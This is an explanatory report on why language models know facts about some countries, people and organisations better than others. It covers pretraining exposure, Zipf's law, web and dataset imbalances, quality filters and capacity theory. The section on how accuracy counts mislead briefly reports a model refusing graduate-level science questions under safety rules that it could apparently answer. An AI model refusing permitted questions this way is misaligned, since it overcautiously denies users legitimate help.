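# Why language models know more about some countries, people and organisations than others

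## What it means for a language model to know a fact

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict text. People use these models to look up facts, but the models answer far better about some parts of the world than others. One such fact is a country's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. Official statistics give this figure for both the United States and Nigeria, and the question is worded the same way for each. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models 100 questions about population and health statistics, posing each question for Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States. In English, the models averaged 49 to 50% right on the UK and the US and 20% on Nigeria. The three strongest models scored 66 to 79% on the UK and US questions, but no model passed 31%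 on the Nigerian ones in any language. However, 81 of the 100 correct answers for Nigeria come from a single survey report, so the test covers fewer independent facts than the number of questions suggests.

An *entity* is a particular thing with a name, such as a country, a person, a company or a river. A *fact* links an entity to a value through an attribute, as in (Dante, birthplace, Florence). Saying that a model "knows" a fact refers both to something that happens in training and to something that happens in a test, and one can happen without the other.

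### From text to weights

A model begins as a large set of random numbers, called weights. Its developers then train it on a *pretraining corpus*, a collection of text that today contains trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the training procedure shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. The penalty at each position is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token.

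Suppose the corpus contains the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", and count "Florence" as one token. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives it a probability of about 1 in 50,000, so the penalty, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, is 10.8. When training has raised the probability to one half, the penalty is 0.7. The network holds the fact only as a tendency to favour "Florence" after words about Dante and birth, not as a record that could be looked up later, and text about everything else keeps changing the same weights. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) says that the expected push a fact gives to the weights is therefore proportional to its share of the corpus.

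Researchers can partly locate such facts. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, used causal tracing on GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models, all now old. This method scrambles the network's internal representation of the entity, restores it at one place at a time, and records where restoring it brings the answer back. For facts that the models had apparently memorised, the middle layers at the last token of the entity's name mattered most. For guesses, late layers at the end of the prompt mattered more. A model can therefore produce the same correct word through different internal processes.

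Facts held this way are less flexible than entries in a database. A model trained on "A is B" does not automatically produce "B is A", as the review *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) notes, and it recalls a fact reliably only if the training text stated it in varied forms. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model sometimes answered correctly under one name for an entity and wrongly under another, even though the fact was the same. For this reason, later work separates encoding, which is storing a fact in the weights, from recall, which is producing it in answer to a differently worded question.

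Researchers usually test what a model knows with *closed-book questions*, which it must answer without searching and without any supplied text. The knowledge it can show this way is called *parametric knowledge*. Many products add *retrieval*, in which software finds documents and gives them to the model, so a test with retrieval also measures the search. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early closed-book test from 2019 that turned facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in [Mask]", and checked how highly the model ranked the right word. Most current tests ask a full question and compare the reply with a list of accepted answers.

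The method of comparing a model's answers with the accepted ones can change its score considerably. El Hamdani, Haffoudhi and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models*, restricted Llama-3.1-70B to one agreed name for each possible answer. Its score rose from 32% to 46%, though some of that gain may have come from the restriction also leaving fewer possible replies. Strictly, then, a closed-book score measures how often a particular model, given a particular wording of the question, produces a string that the marking rule accepts.

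### Popularity, documentation and exposure

It is tempting to explain the Nigerian result by saying that Nigeria is "less well known". That phrase runs together four quantities.

- *Popularity* is public attention to an entity. Researchers usually measure it by Wikipedia page views.
- *Documentation* is the amount of text about an entity that exists and that someone could collect, whether or not anybody reads it.
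- *Exposure of an entity* is the number of times it appears in the text on which a given model trained.
- *Exposure of a fact* is the number of times that text states the particular fact.

An invented case shows how far they can part. A famous footballer draws ten million page views a year, and a corpus mentions him two million times. Nearly all the mentions are match reports, and only thirty say where he was born. A fourteenth-century bishop draws four hundred page views and has sixty mentions, but fifty-five of them repeat a biographical entry that opens with his birthplace. The footballer is far ahead in popularity and in exposure as an entity. Yet the corpus states the bishop's birthplace more often, and a model could easily get the bishop right and the footballer wrong. (The bishop's advantage is smaller than it looks, since fifty-five copies of one sentence offer little variety of wording.)

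*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) found that, in real corpora, counts of a single entity no longer predicted accuracy when the entities in the question and answer rarely appeared in the same document. The paper therefore counted *relevant documents*, those that mention both entities.

The figures in the Nigerian test are all public, but they may seldom appear in training data in a form models learn from. Each sits in a table inside a PDF report, while pretraining corpora consist mostly of running prose. Afolabi and colleagues offer this as their explanation. They have not tested it by training a model on the tables, but another of their results fits it. Prose mentions leaders and landmarks much more often than survey estimates, and on questions about all 54 African countries, Claude Opus 5 scored 98% on politics, 96% on culture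 and 26% on official statistics.

Afolabi and colleagues' argument about prominence is weaker. They conclude that prominence cannot account for the Nigerian gap because the US has a much larger online presence than the UK, yet the models' scores for the two countries were within a point of each other. But both countries may already have so much text online that more adds little.

Because most developers keep their corpora secret, researchers often use popularity as a proxy for exposure. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) tested this proxy in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, using the OLMo models, whose corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens is open. They counted mentions of 2,000 entities and compared the ranking with page views. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.76 overall, but 0.10 among the rarest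 entities and 0.41 among the most common. The correlations within these groups are lower partly because the counts span a narrower range. The sampling also raised the overall figure, because it included only the 200 rarest and 200 most common entities of each type. Page views can therefore help separate common entities from rare ones, but they are close to useless for ranking rare entities against each other.

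Page views also don't measure how well documented an entity is. *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual errors, therefore scores an entity's prominence separately from its "information coverage", which includes the length of its Wikipedia page and the number of recorded statements about it.

### Zipf's law

Exposure is extremely unequal, and the inequality follows a regular pattern. Zipf's law holds that an item's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank: *f*(*r*) ≈ *C*/*r*, where *r* is the rank and *C* is the frequency of the most common item. The invented numbers below describe a corpus that mentions a million entities and follows the law exactly.

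| Rank of entity | Mentions of that entity | Share of all mentions that go to entities up to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

The most-mentioned 0.1% of entities account for half of all mentions. The 90% of entities with fewer than ten mentions each account for 16% in total. Researchers call these rare entities and facts the *long tail*, although Badhe and colleagues found no agreed definition of where it begins.

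Real data are less tidy but similarly lopsided. *On the Value of Wikipedia as a Gateway to the Web* (2021) reports that in April 2019, half of Wikipedia's 5.8 million articles had fewer than 42 views, against an average of about 700, and the 1,550 most-read articles received a tenth of all views. These figures count page views rather than mentions in a corpus, but the skew is of the same kind.

On a linear axis that runs to a million mentions, entities with 10 and 1,000 mentions both fall within the first thousandth of its length, so nearly all the data of interest is crowded near zero. A logarithmic axis gives every tenfold increase the same width. When both axes are logarithmic, Zipf's law becomes a straight line, because log *f* = log *C* − log *r*. Researchers also average accuracy within tenfold bins (1 to 10 documents, 10 to 100, and so on), so that rare facts get their own points on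 the graph. A steady climb on a logarithmic axis means that each equal gain in accuracy requires ten times as much text as the one before.

### How a count of correct answers can mislead

A model can complete a statement correctly without knowing the fact. Given "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it may produce "Sweden" because it has learned where she was born or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova and colleagues showed that models use such shortcuts by testing them on invented people, whose birthplaces no model can have memorised. They also re-examined 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier studies had treated as known. The model probably relied on shortcuts for 510 of them, and 365 concerned subjects too obscure for memorisation to be likely.

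Guessing from names also distorts comparisons between popular and obscure entities. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, found that accuracy on questions about an entity's country was high and hardly varied with popularity, which suggests that the models were inferring the country from the name.

Multiple-choice formats make guessing even easier. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected questions about events after the release of the OLMo 2 models and kept only those that three of these models got wrong in all eleven open-ended attempts. When given a choice of answers, the models still picked the right one 33 to 44% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

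Refusals lower the count of correct answers, because a model that declines when unsure gives up the lucky guesses it would get by always answering. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted wrong answers and refusals separately over 6,000 questions. Grok 4 and GPT-5 both got 39% right, but Grok 4 gave wrong answers to about 39% of all the questions and GPT-5 to about 49%. The rest were partly right or unanswered. The paper's index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. In more recent results from Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher on the index, by 54 to 46.

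A model may know the answer to a question it refuses. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 56% on a set of graduate-level science questions when its refusals under safety rules counted as errors, and 93% when an older model answered the refused questions instead.

Refusals in a geographic audit can be a poor measure of what a model knows. In *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance*, Hung (2026) asked Llama-3 8B for AI statistics on 213 countries and territories and found that refusals clustered in Sub-Saharan Africa. But the questions concerned 2025 and the model dates from 2024, so any number it gave could only be a guess, and declining was the better reply. Hung did not check the numbers the model gave.

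A model's score depends as much on the choice of questions as on the marking. TriviaQA, a widely used set, mostly asks about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents in the corpora that Kandpal and colleagues searched, so a high score on it says little about how well a model knows rarer facts. In *ListQA* (2026), 78% of the questions concern North America, so the models' worst results, which were on Africa and Asia, barely affect the overall score.

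A test measures only what its designers thought to ask, a problem that Giordano and Razniewski (2026) call "availability bias" in *Beyond Questions*. They instead name an entity and ask a model for everything it knows about it, using 10,000 titles drawn at random from Wikipedia. But they dropped articles under 2,000 characters and entities with fewer than ten recorded statements, because they needed material to check the answers against. The least documented entities are left out of such a test, as they are left out of a corpus, because too little is written about them.

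### What each kind of evidence can establish

Mathematical theory can explain why a model of limited size should favour facts that appear often, given assumptions about how it stores them, but cannot show that real models meet those assumptions. Training experiments can establish cause because the experimenter decides how often each fact appears. However, they typically use small models and invented facts, and it is an open question how far their results apply to the largest models.

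Searches of open corpora study real facts and real models, but they mostly find correlations, and rare facts may be hard for other reasons too. Ye and colleagues also matched exact strings, which misses paraphrases, and could study only one family of models. Tests of frontier models show what the best current systems can answer. Because the training corpora are closed, however, researchers cannot tell from a wrong answer alone whether the fact was missing from the corpus or was there and the model failed to produce it. Audits by country, person or company measure the gap that users face, but they are the weakest guide to its cause, because a country with little text about it in the corpus often also differs from others in its language and in how it publishes records.

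## Which countries, people and organisations web text describes

The training corpus of the OLMo 2 models is open, so researchers can count how often it mentions each country. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories, combining variants of a name such as "U.S.A." and "United States". The table shows five of these counts beside rounded population figures.

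| Country | Mentions in the corpus | Population | Mentions per inhabitant |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 441 million | 1.4 billion | 0.3 |
| Germany | 216.5 million | 84 million | 2.6 |
| France | 211.6 million | 68 million | 3.1 |
| Brazil | 67.3 million | 212 million | 0.3 |
| Luxembourg | 6.8 million | 0.7 million | 10 |

China has 65 times as many mentions as Luxembourg, and Luxembourg is far from the bottom of the list. The most mentioned country has 8,600 times as many mentions as the least mentioned, which has roughly 50,000 if China is at the top and more if another country is. Even without the extremes, the count at the 95th percentile is 470 times the count at the 5th. The Gini coefficient is 0.77, on a scale where 0 means every country has an equal share and values approach 1 as a single country comes to have everything.

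For facts that each country has only one of, such as its capital or fertility rate, the total number of mentions matters more than the number per inhabitant. But a populous country also has more towns, companies and politicians to write about, and for facts about these the number per inhabitant is the better guide. Brazil has three times the population of France and a third of the mentions, so a Brazilian mayor or manufacturer probably gets much less text than a French one of similar standing.

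People get far fewer mentions than countries. In a sample of about a billion tokens from the same corpus, Chan and colleagues found between 26 and 165,998 mentions of each country, and between 0 and 9,598 of each notable person on their list.

### Agreement between corpora

OLMo 2's developers might have chosen an unusual mixture of text, but Kandpal and colleagues found that older corpora were similar in which questions they covered most. They counted the relevant documents for the same TriviaQA questions in five English collections, the largest of which was the 825-gigabyte Pile, and ranked the questions by count in each. The rank correlations between collections ran from 0.87 to 0.97. The lowest values all involved Wikipedia, and every pair among the other four collections had a correlation of at least 0.94.

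Part of this agreement comes from shared sources. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini, 2025) describes C4 as a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots, and the Pile as a combination of Common Crawl pages, Wikipedia and books. Shared sources cannot explain all of the agreement, however. OpenWebText consists of pages that Reddit users linked to, and its counts still correlate at 0.91 with Wikipedia's, so people writing for quite different purposes seem to write about the same things.

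However, the correlations probably overstate the agreement on rare facts. TriviaQA contains few questions about rare facts, and Kandpal and colleagues dropped any question for which they found no relevant document. They also used the same software to recognise entities in all five corpora, so any entity it tends to miss would have a low count in all of them.

Adding more web text of the same kind multiplies every count by about the same factor. Five times as much text would take China from 441 million mentions to 2.2 billion and Luxembourg from 6.8 million to 34 million, so China would still have about 65 times as many. A fact with three relevant documents would have about fifteen, which may help a model learn it, but its rank would not change. To move an entity up the ranking, a developer has to add a lot of text with a different composition. A small source can do little by volume alone.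 Wikipedia supplies less than 0.1% of OLMo 2's training tokens, while web pages supply over 95%, according to *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025).

Image captions, which developers collect from the web to train models on pictures, show a similar concentration. *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?* (2026) found that the same countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan, India and China, recurred among the ten most frequent in several caption collections. Iceland came first in one collection, CC12M, which the paper suggests may be due to quirks of collection or repeated content.

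A skewed count can be fair, since landlocked countries ought to have fewer captions about beaches. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) therefore compared the captions for various things with how common those things are in each country. Even with a margin of a factor of 1.5, on average 34% of countries were under-represented and 32% over-represented, so real differences between countries explain only part of the skew.

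### What audits of datasets count

Audits of who made each dataset show some of the largest imbalances. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traced nearly 4,000 public datasets to 659 organisations in 67 countries. Organisations in North America and Europe made the datasets containing 93% of the text tokens, while those in Africa and South America accounted for less than 0.2% of the material in each medium. The Gini coefficient for text was 0.92 and had not changed significantly since 2013, although the number of countries taking part had grown every year.

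These numbers are weak evidence of which countries the text describes. If a university in California compiles Wikipedia articles about Ghana, the audit assigns the dataset to North America. The audit's text datasets are also for post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions, rather than for pretraining. The 0.2% figure supports the claim that people in regions such as South America rarely decide what goes into public datasets. Almeida and colleagues go further than the figure supports when they cite it as evidence that pretraining corpora contain little about those regions.

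*AtlasNLP* (2026) comes closer to measuring what text describes, because it records which country a language dataset represents. It covers datasets published through the main association for computational linguistics. Of 197 countries, 39 have no dataset that names them and 121 have ten or fewer. But only 18% of the records name any country, so some of those 39 may be represented in datasets whose records don't name them.

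### Who writes web pages

The counts are unequal first because of differences in who has a website. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) collected 10.3 million English-language websites that have an "about" page and used the places named on that page to assign 6.5 million of them to a country. The United States had 3.0 million, the United Kingdom 803,000, India 335,000, and all of Central Asia 4,600.

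Restricting the collection to English favours English-speaking countries, but language cannot explain the differences among those countries. New Zealand had 78,000 sites, while Nigeria, whose official language is English, had 30,000. Nigeria's population is more than forty times as large, so New Zealand had over a hundred times as many sites per inhabitant. Lucy and colleagues attribute the overall pattern partly to the global digital divide. Their method may exaggerate the pattern, since it would miss a business that has only a page on a social network.

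Three-quarters of the sites belonged to organisations. Much of this text consists of firms advertising products, so its volume doesn't mean that corpora describe organisations well. Among sites associated with Eastern Asia, 29% fell into a single topic cluster about equipment and production quality. Some of China's many mentions may also come from product advertising. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) found that China was the country named most often in the captions of a large image collection, with 1.78 million images, but only 23% of those images showed a person. A caption such as "kettle made in China" adds to the country's count but gives a model almost no information about China.

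In *FineWeb-CLaR*, Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026) used clues such as the country ending of a web address to try to label where documents came from. They covered 30.9 billion documents in two open corpora, FineWeb for English and FineWeb2 for other languages, and found differences of more than a hundredfold between world regions. The largest group was English-language pages from the United Kingdom, with 1.33 billion documents. The UK's lead over the US is probably an artefact, because American sites mostly use ".com", which gives no country, and 74% of all documents received no label. Even labels in the highest confidence tier matched the region the page declared in only 41% of a sample.

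### The press, official records and Wikipedia

The press is the main source of text about many people and organisations that do not write about themselves. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) found that 1% of the 311,000 web domains in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* came first, with about 1.5% each, and British, American and Canadian outlets filled the rest of the top ten. These outlets cover the whole world, but they are unlikely to mention a provincial governor in Malawi unless something unusual happens.

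In other countries, the state often runs the press. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for the addresses of state media and extracted 118 million articles. The dataset covers only the 136 countries with more than 10,000 pages each, so it leaves out those whose state media barely appear in the corpora. Where a country has few other sites, one outlet may supply most of a model's training text about it. In data not limited to news sites, Al Ghussin and colleagues found that a single domain supplied more than half of the documents in 34% of the combinations of language and region they analysed.

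Text collected from the web covers official statistics unevenly, even though nearly every government publishes them. Some figures, including Nigeria's, are in PDF tables, which a procedure like that of Almeida and colleagues misses because it extracts text from the HTML code of web pages. Such figures can still be collected if journalists and bloggers regularly quote them in prose, so they are more likely to be missing for countries with a small press.

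Wikipedia in turn depends on the press. Its English edition generally allows an article on a subject only if the subject has received significant coverage in reliable, independent sources. This rule keeps out advertising and invented people, but it also excludes subjects that those sources have neglected. An executive in a country with few newspapers may not qualify, even if equally senior executives whom newspapers have profiled qualify easily.

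Volunteer editors' choices add to this. Gururangan and colleagues review research showing that Wikipedia's editors have long had a gender imbalance, which affects who gets written about and how, and that rural areas have fewer editors and thinner coverage. They also list the ten people whom English Wikipedia mentioned most often. Seven were US presidents, two were figures central to Christianity, and the only woman was Queen Victoria. A list of ten names is weak evidence about millions of biographies, and since most past heads of state were men, some of the imbalance reflects history rather than editors' choices.

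### Little text, or text that the corpus leaves out

English FineWeb contains over 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. FineWeb2, which covers all other languages, contains a little over 3 trillion words. *FineWeb2* (2025) breaks that total down by language:

| Language | Billions of words in FineWeb2 |
|---|---|
| Russian | 589 |
| Mandarin Chinese | 544 |
| Japanese | 331 |
| German | 262 |
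| Spanish | 262 |
| French | 221 |
| Italian | 139 |
| Portuguese | 110 |
| Indonesian | 60 |
| Vietnamese | 51 |

The order does not follow the number of speakers. Italian has more than twice as many words as Indonesian, though about three times as many people speak Indonesian. (Counts for Chinese and Japanese depend on how software divides the text into words, since neither script puts spaces between them.)

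A country can therefore be rare in a corpus because few people have published text about it, or because much of that text is in a language the corpus mostly leaves out. The second reason largely applies to Brazil. Portuguese makes up only about 2% of the pages in a Common Crawl snapshot, yet Almeida and colleagues gathered over 120 billion tokens of it from three snapshots. The OLMo 2 corpus is mostly English, so its 67.3 million mentions of Brazil mainly reflect how often people write about the country in English. A developer could raise that number by including more Portuguese.

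Al Ghussin and colleagues found 546 documents from Malawi in Chichewa, a major language of the country, in the whole of FineWeb and FineWeb2. Malawians also publish in English, so the figure understates what the web contains about the country, but anything recorded only in Chichewa is almost entirely missing. Repeating the 546 documents many times would add no new facts, so someone would have to write down the missing information or digitise what exists on paper.

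A region can seem to lack web text because of how a corpus was sampled. Early versions of Al Ghussin and colleagues' analysis used a sample containing about one-fiftieth of the English text, and in that sample the Caribbean seemed to lack text on every cultural topic they checked. These gaps disappeared when they reran the analysis on the full corpus, because most of the region's text was in English and the sampling had removed it. The analysis counted a region as having text on a topic if it had at least 50 documents, which is a low bar, so the Caribbean may still have much less text than other regions.

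### What filters remove

Developers discard much of the text a crawler collects before training a model, and the amount depends partly on the rules they choose. When Almeida and colleagues built their Portuguese corpus, they removed about 40% of pages as duplicates. They then tried two sets of rules that earlier developers had used to remove poor text, based on features such as length and punctuation. One set removed about 20% of the documents and the other about 43%.

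Other filters learn what good text looks like from examples. GPT-3's filter was a classifier that learned which words distinguish random web pages from Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. It then estimated the probability that each new page belonged to the second group, and pages with higher scores were more likely to enter the corpus. Filters like this give Wikipedia influence over far more of the training text than its own share suggests.

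Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools and from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas received higher scores, but each effect was small. The average score was one percentage point higher where local home values were twice as high, or where the share of adults with a degree was 17 points higher. Together, the school and neighbourhood characteristics explained 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much more influence. Opinion pieces about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, so the filter did not favour accuracy.

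Lucy and colleagues tested ten filters on pages from the websites they had collected. Some were quality filters like GPT-3's, and others were meant to keep only English text. One widely used set of quality rules removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of pages from sites about law. Many of the fashion pages were lists of products with few full sentences. A law firm's description of itself is therefore more likely to be kept than a clothing maker's, even if both are equally accurate.

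Occupation also affected which pages the filters kept. When the researchers used the GPT-3-style filter to discard the lowest-scoring tenth of pages, it removed 33% of those by home inspectors. When they kept only the highest-scoring tenth, 38% of pages by news correspondents survived. Across all five quality filters that learn from reference texts, pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored somewhat lower. Nearly every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the organisations' polished text to do better.

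The clearest regional losses were in Asia. One language-detection program was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages were in English but contained many names of local people, places and products, which the program misclassified as another language. Others gave the same text in two languages. The weak correlation between a country's GDP and its losses disappeared when the researchers excluded China.

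These experiments tested each filter separately, whereas developers usually apply several in a row, and newer corpora often use classifiers that score pages for educational value. But the quality filters can explain only a little of the gap between countries. The quality rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe, and Central Asia was among the regions that lost least. Before the researchers applied those rules, the collection already contained about 700 times as many websites from Northern America as from Central Asia. Part of that gap probably arose because they had kept only pages that a language-detection program classed as English.

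## Theory: why a model of limited size stores frequent facts first

The OLMo 2 corpus mentions Luxembourg 6.8 million times. If only one mention in 10,000 gave the country's fertility rate, the corpus would state the figure 680 times. A theory of uneven knowledge therefore has to explain why a model can fail on facts that its training text repeats hundreds of times, as well as on facts that the text never states. Researchers attribute the first kind of failure to the model's limited capacity and the second to gaps in the text.

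### What a stored bit is worth

Gu and colleagues assume a fully trained model can store *M* bits of information about the world, and ask how a perfect learner would use that capacity. The goal of training is to make the average penalty per token, or *loss*, as small as possible. With logarithms to base 2, the penalty −log *p* is measured in bits.

Suppose a text names a person's employer, and a model gives each of 256 companies, including the right one, a probability of 1/256. The model incurs a penalty of 8 bits each time the text states the fact. To remove the penalty, it must use 8 bits of capacity to store which company is right. Let *f*, the frequency of the fact, be the share of all positions in the training text at which this employer comes next. Storing the fact lowers the average penalty by 8*f* bits, or *f* bits for each bit of capacity used.

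A fact with more possible answers gives the same return. A birth date with 32,768 possible values takes 15 bits to store and saves 15 bits at each occurrence, which is again *f* per bit. Gu and colleagues prove the general result for a collection of facts that all have frequency *f*. The lowest loss that a model of capacity *M* can reach is

*C* + *f* · max(*H* − *M*, 0),

where *H* is the number of bits in all the facts together and *C* is the loss that would remain if the model knew every one of them. The loss falls in a straight line as capacity grows, until the model has stored everything. If the facts differ in frequency, a perfect learner fills its capacity with the most frequent ones first.

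### The threshold frequency

A model's limited capacity has to hold facts as well as everything else that helps to predict text, such as grammar, spelling and common phrases. The loss on web text usually falls as a power of model size, so Gu and colleagues write it as *C* + *A*·*M*^(−α), where *M* is the model's capacity and *A* and α are constants that researchers can estimate from trained models. Differentiating this expression gives the reduction in loss from one more bit of capacity, *A*α·*M*^(−α−1). This reduction shrinks as the model grows, because a larger model has already stored the most useful patterns.

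The return on a fact does not shrink. It is *f* for the first bit and *f* for the last. A perfect learner therefore spends its capacity on the rest of the text until another bit there would bring less than *f*, and only then stores the fact. Setting the two returns equal gives the threshold frequency:

*f*_thres = *A*α · *M*^(−(α+1)).

(Strictly, the return on web text also depends on its share of the training mixture, but that share is close to 1 when the facts take up little of the text.)

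If a set of facts are equally frequent, a model just below the critical size stores none of them. Above that size, every additional bit of capacity goes to these facts until the model has stored them all.

Frequency in this formula means a fact's share of the text. Adding more text of the same kind does not change these shares, so the same facts stay above the threshold. More text can still help a model that has not trained for long enough, but the theory does not cover that case.

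### How much larger a model has to be

Gu and colleagues estimated α at about 0.283 from the loss of small models on web text. With this value, the threshold falls as *M*^(−1.283), so a model ten times larger has a threshold about 19 times lower (10^1.283 ≈ 19). The table applies this rule to an invented starting threshold of 1,000 statements per trillion tokens for a model with a billion parameters. It assumes that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as training experiments suggest.

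| Parameters | Threshold (statements per trillion tokens) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 52 |
| 100 billion | 2.7 |
| 1 trillion | 0.14 |

In the last row, the threshold is below one statement per trillion tokens. A model of that size trained on a trillion tokens would have room for every fact the corpus states even once, so its wrong answers would need an explanation other than lack of capacity.

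The same rule predicts how much larger a model must be to store the same fact about a less mentioned country. China has 65 times as many mentions as Luxembourg. If the same share of each country's mentions states its fertility rate, a model that can store Luxembourg's rate must be at least 65^(1/1.283), or about 26, times as large as one just large enough to store China's. For the most and least mentioned countries, whose mentions differ 8,600-fold, the ratio is about 1,200.

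These multiples are extrapolated from small models, the largest of which Gu and colleagues trained with 6.9 billion parameters. The multiples are also sensitive to the exponent. When Gu and colleagues measured the threshold directly on invented biographies, they found an exponent of 1.152 rather than 1.283, which would make the step from China to Luxembourg 37-fold rather than 26-fold. The assumption of equal shares may also be wrong, since some of China's mentions may come from product advertising.

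### Why accuracy rises in a straight line

Taking logarithms of the threshold formula gives log *f*_thres = constant − 1.283 log *M*. Suppose a test sorts its questions into ten bands of rarity, each covering a tenfold range of frequency and holding a tenth of the questions, and a model correctly answers only the questions above its threshold. Each tenfold increase in model size then lowers the threshold by 1.283 bands, which adds about 13 percentage points to the score. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of model size is therefore a straight line.

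The line depends on the test as well as the model. Most of TriviaQA's questions fall within a thousandfold range of frequency. By the same arithmetic, a model would go from failing nearly all of these questions to answering nearly all of them as it grew about 220 times larger, and further growth would hardly change its score. A test with the same number of questions in each frequency band, and with much rarer facts, would continue to distinguish between models at much larger sizes.

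Real models shift gradually from ignorance to knowledge as facts become more frequent. But if the chance of a correct answer depends only on how far a fact's frequency is above or below the threshold, accuracy still rises in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, bending only near the floor and ceiling of the test. Older measurements fit this pattern. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Kandpal and colleagues' finding that accuracy on rare facts rose with the logarithm of model size in the BLOOM family, where a straight line accounted for 98% of the variation.

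### Where the power law may come from

Gu and colleagues base their power law for web text on measurements. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression*, derive one from how knowledge is distributed in text. In their model, each sentence expresses an item of knowledge in some grammatical form. They compare the items to tables in a restaurant. Each new customer occasionally starts a new table but usually joins an occupied one, and is more likely to join a table where more people are sitting. A few tables become very full and most stay nearly empty, as in Zipf's law. New tables keep appearing, but more and more slowly, as in Heaps' law, which describes how the number of distinct words grows with the length of a text.

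Pan and colleagues assume that the item at rank *k* has a frequency proportional to *k*^(−*s*), with *s* greater than 1. This is slightly steeper than the simplest form of Zipf's law, in which *s* = 1. They prove that the best possible model of limited capacity *M* learns only the items down to a rank proportional to *M*. The rarest item it learns therefore has a frequency proportional to *M*^(−*s*), and the remaining avoidable loss is proportional to *M*^(1−*s*).

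With *s* = 1.283, the loss falls as *M*^(−0.283) and the threshold as *M*^(−1.283), the same relation that Gu and colleagues derived in a different way. On this account, the long tail of facts is why language models improve smoothly with size, since each increase in capacity lets them store the next rarest facts. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exponent from an independent measurement, *s* = 1.23, for the frequencies of 65,026 concepts in a database of scholarly works.

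This result depends on some facts being more frequent than others. When Pan and colleagues trained models on facts that all had the same frequency, the loss stayed nearly flat as model size increased, then dropped sharply at a critical size.

### Whether real training behaves like a perfect learner

Both derivations assume a learner that uses its capacity as well as possible. Real training only adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text, and no step compares the value of one bit with that of another.

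In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) tested whether frequent material still comes first. They trained networks of different widths on a mixture of 32 simple numerical tasks, each of which every network was able to learn. The networks kept features roughly in order of frequency multiplied by strength (how much of a task's variation the feature accounts for). Narrow networks therefore did badly on rare tasks, even though they had enough capacity to represent them.

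To see what happened between appearances of a rare task, the researchers then withheld it for up to 1,280 training steps and reintroduced it in a batch, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned a little at each reintroduction and lost it again when updates for the common tasks resumed. Wide networks had already learned the common tasks well, so those updates were weak and the rare task's features could build up. The researchers saw the same pattern when they added new tasks to the training text of OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks.

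This is good evidence that the order of learning does not depend on a perfect learner. It is weaker evidence about how high the threshold is, since a real model that keeps forgetting may need a higher frequency than the formula gives. Another limitation is that the added material consisted of tasks rather than facts about entities.

Smith and colleagues derive a frequency threshold from a different starting point. A network stores more concepts than it has independent directions to represent them in, so the representations overlap and interfere. Frequent concepts leave a stronger signal, and a model recalls a concept when its signal exceeds the interference. Larger models have less interference because the typical overlap between two random directions in a space with *N* dimensions is about 1/√*N*.

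Researchers asked 16 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, for academic references on 24 topics. An S-shaped curve based on the logarithms of model size and of the number of publications on the topic explained 60% of the variation in reference quality. Within single model families, straight-line fits explained 74 to 94%.

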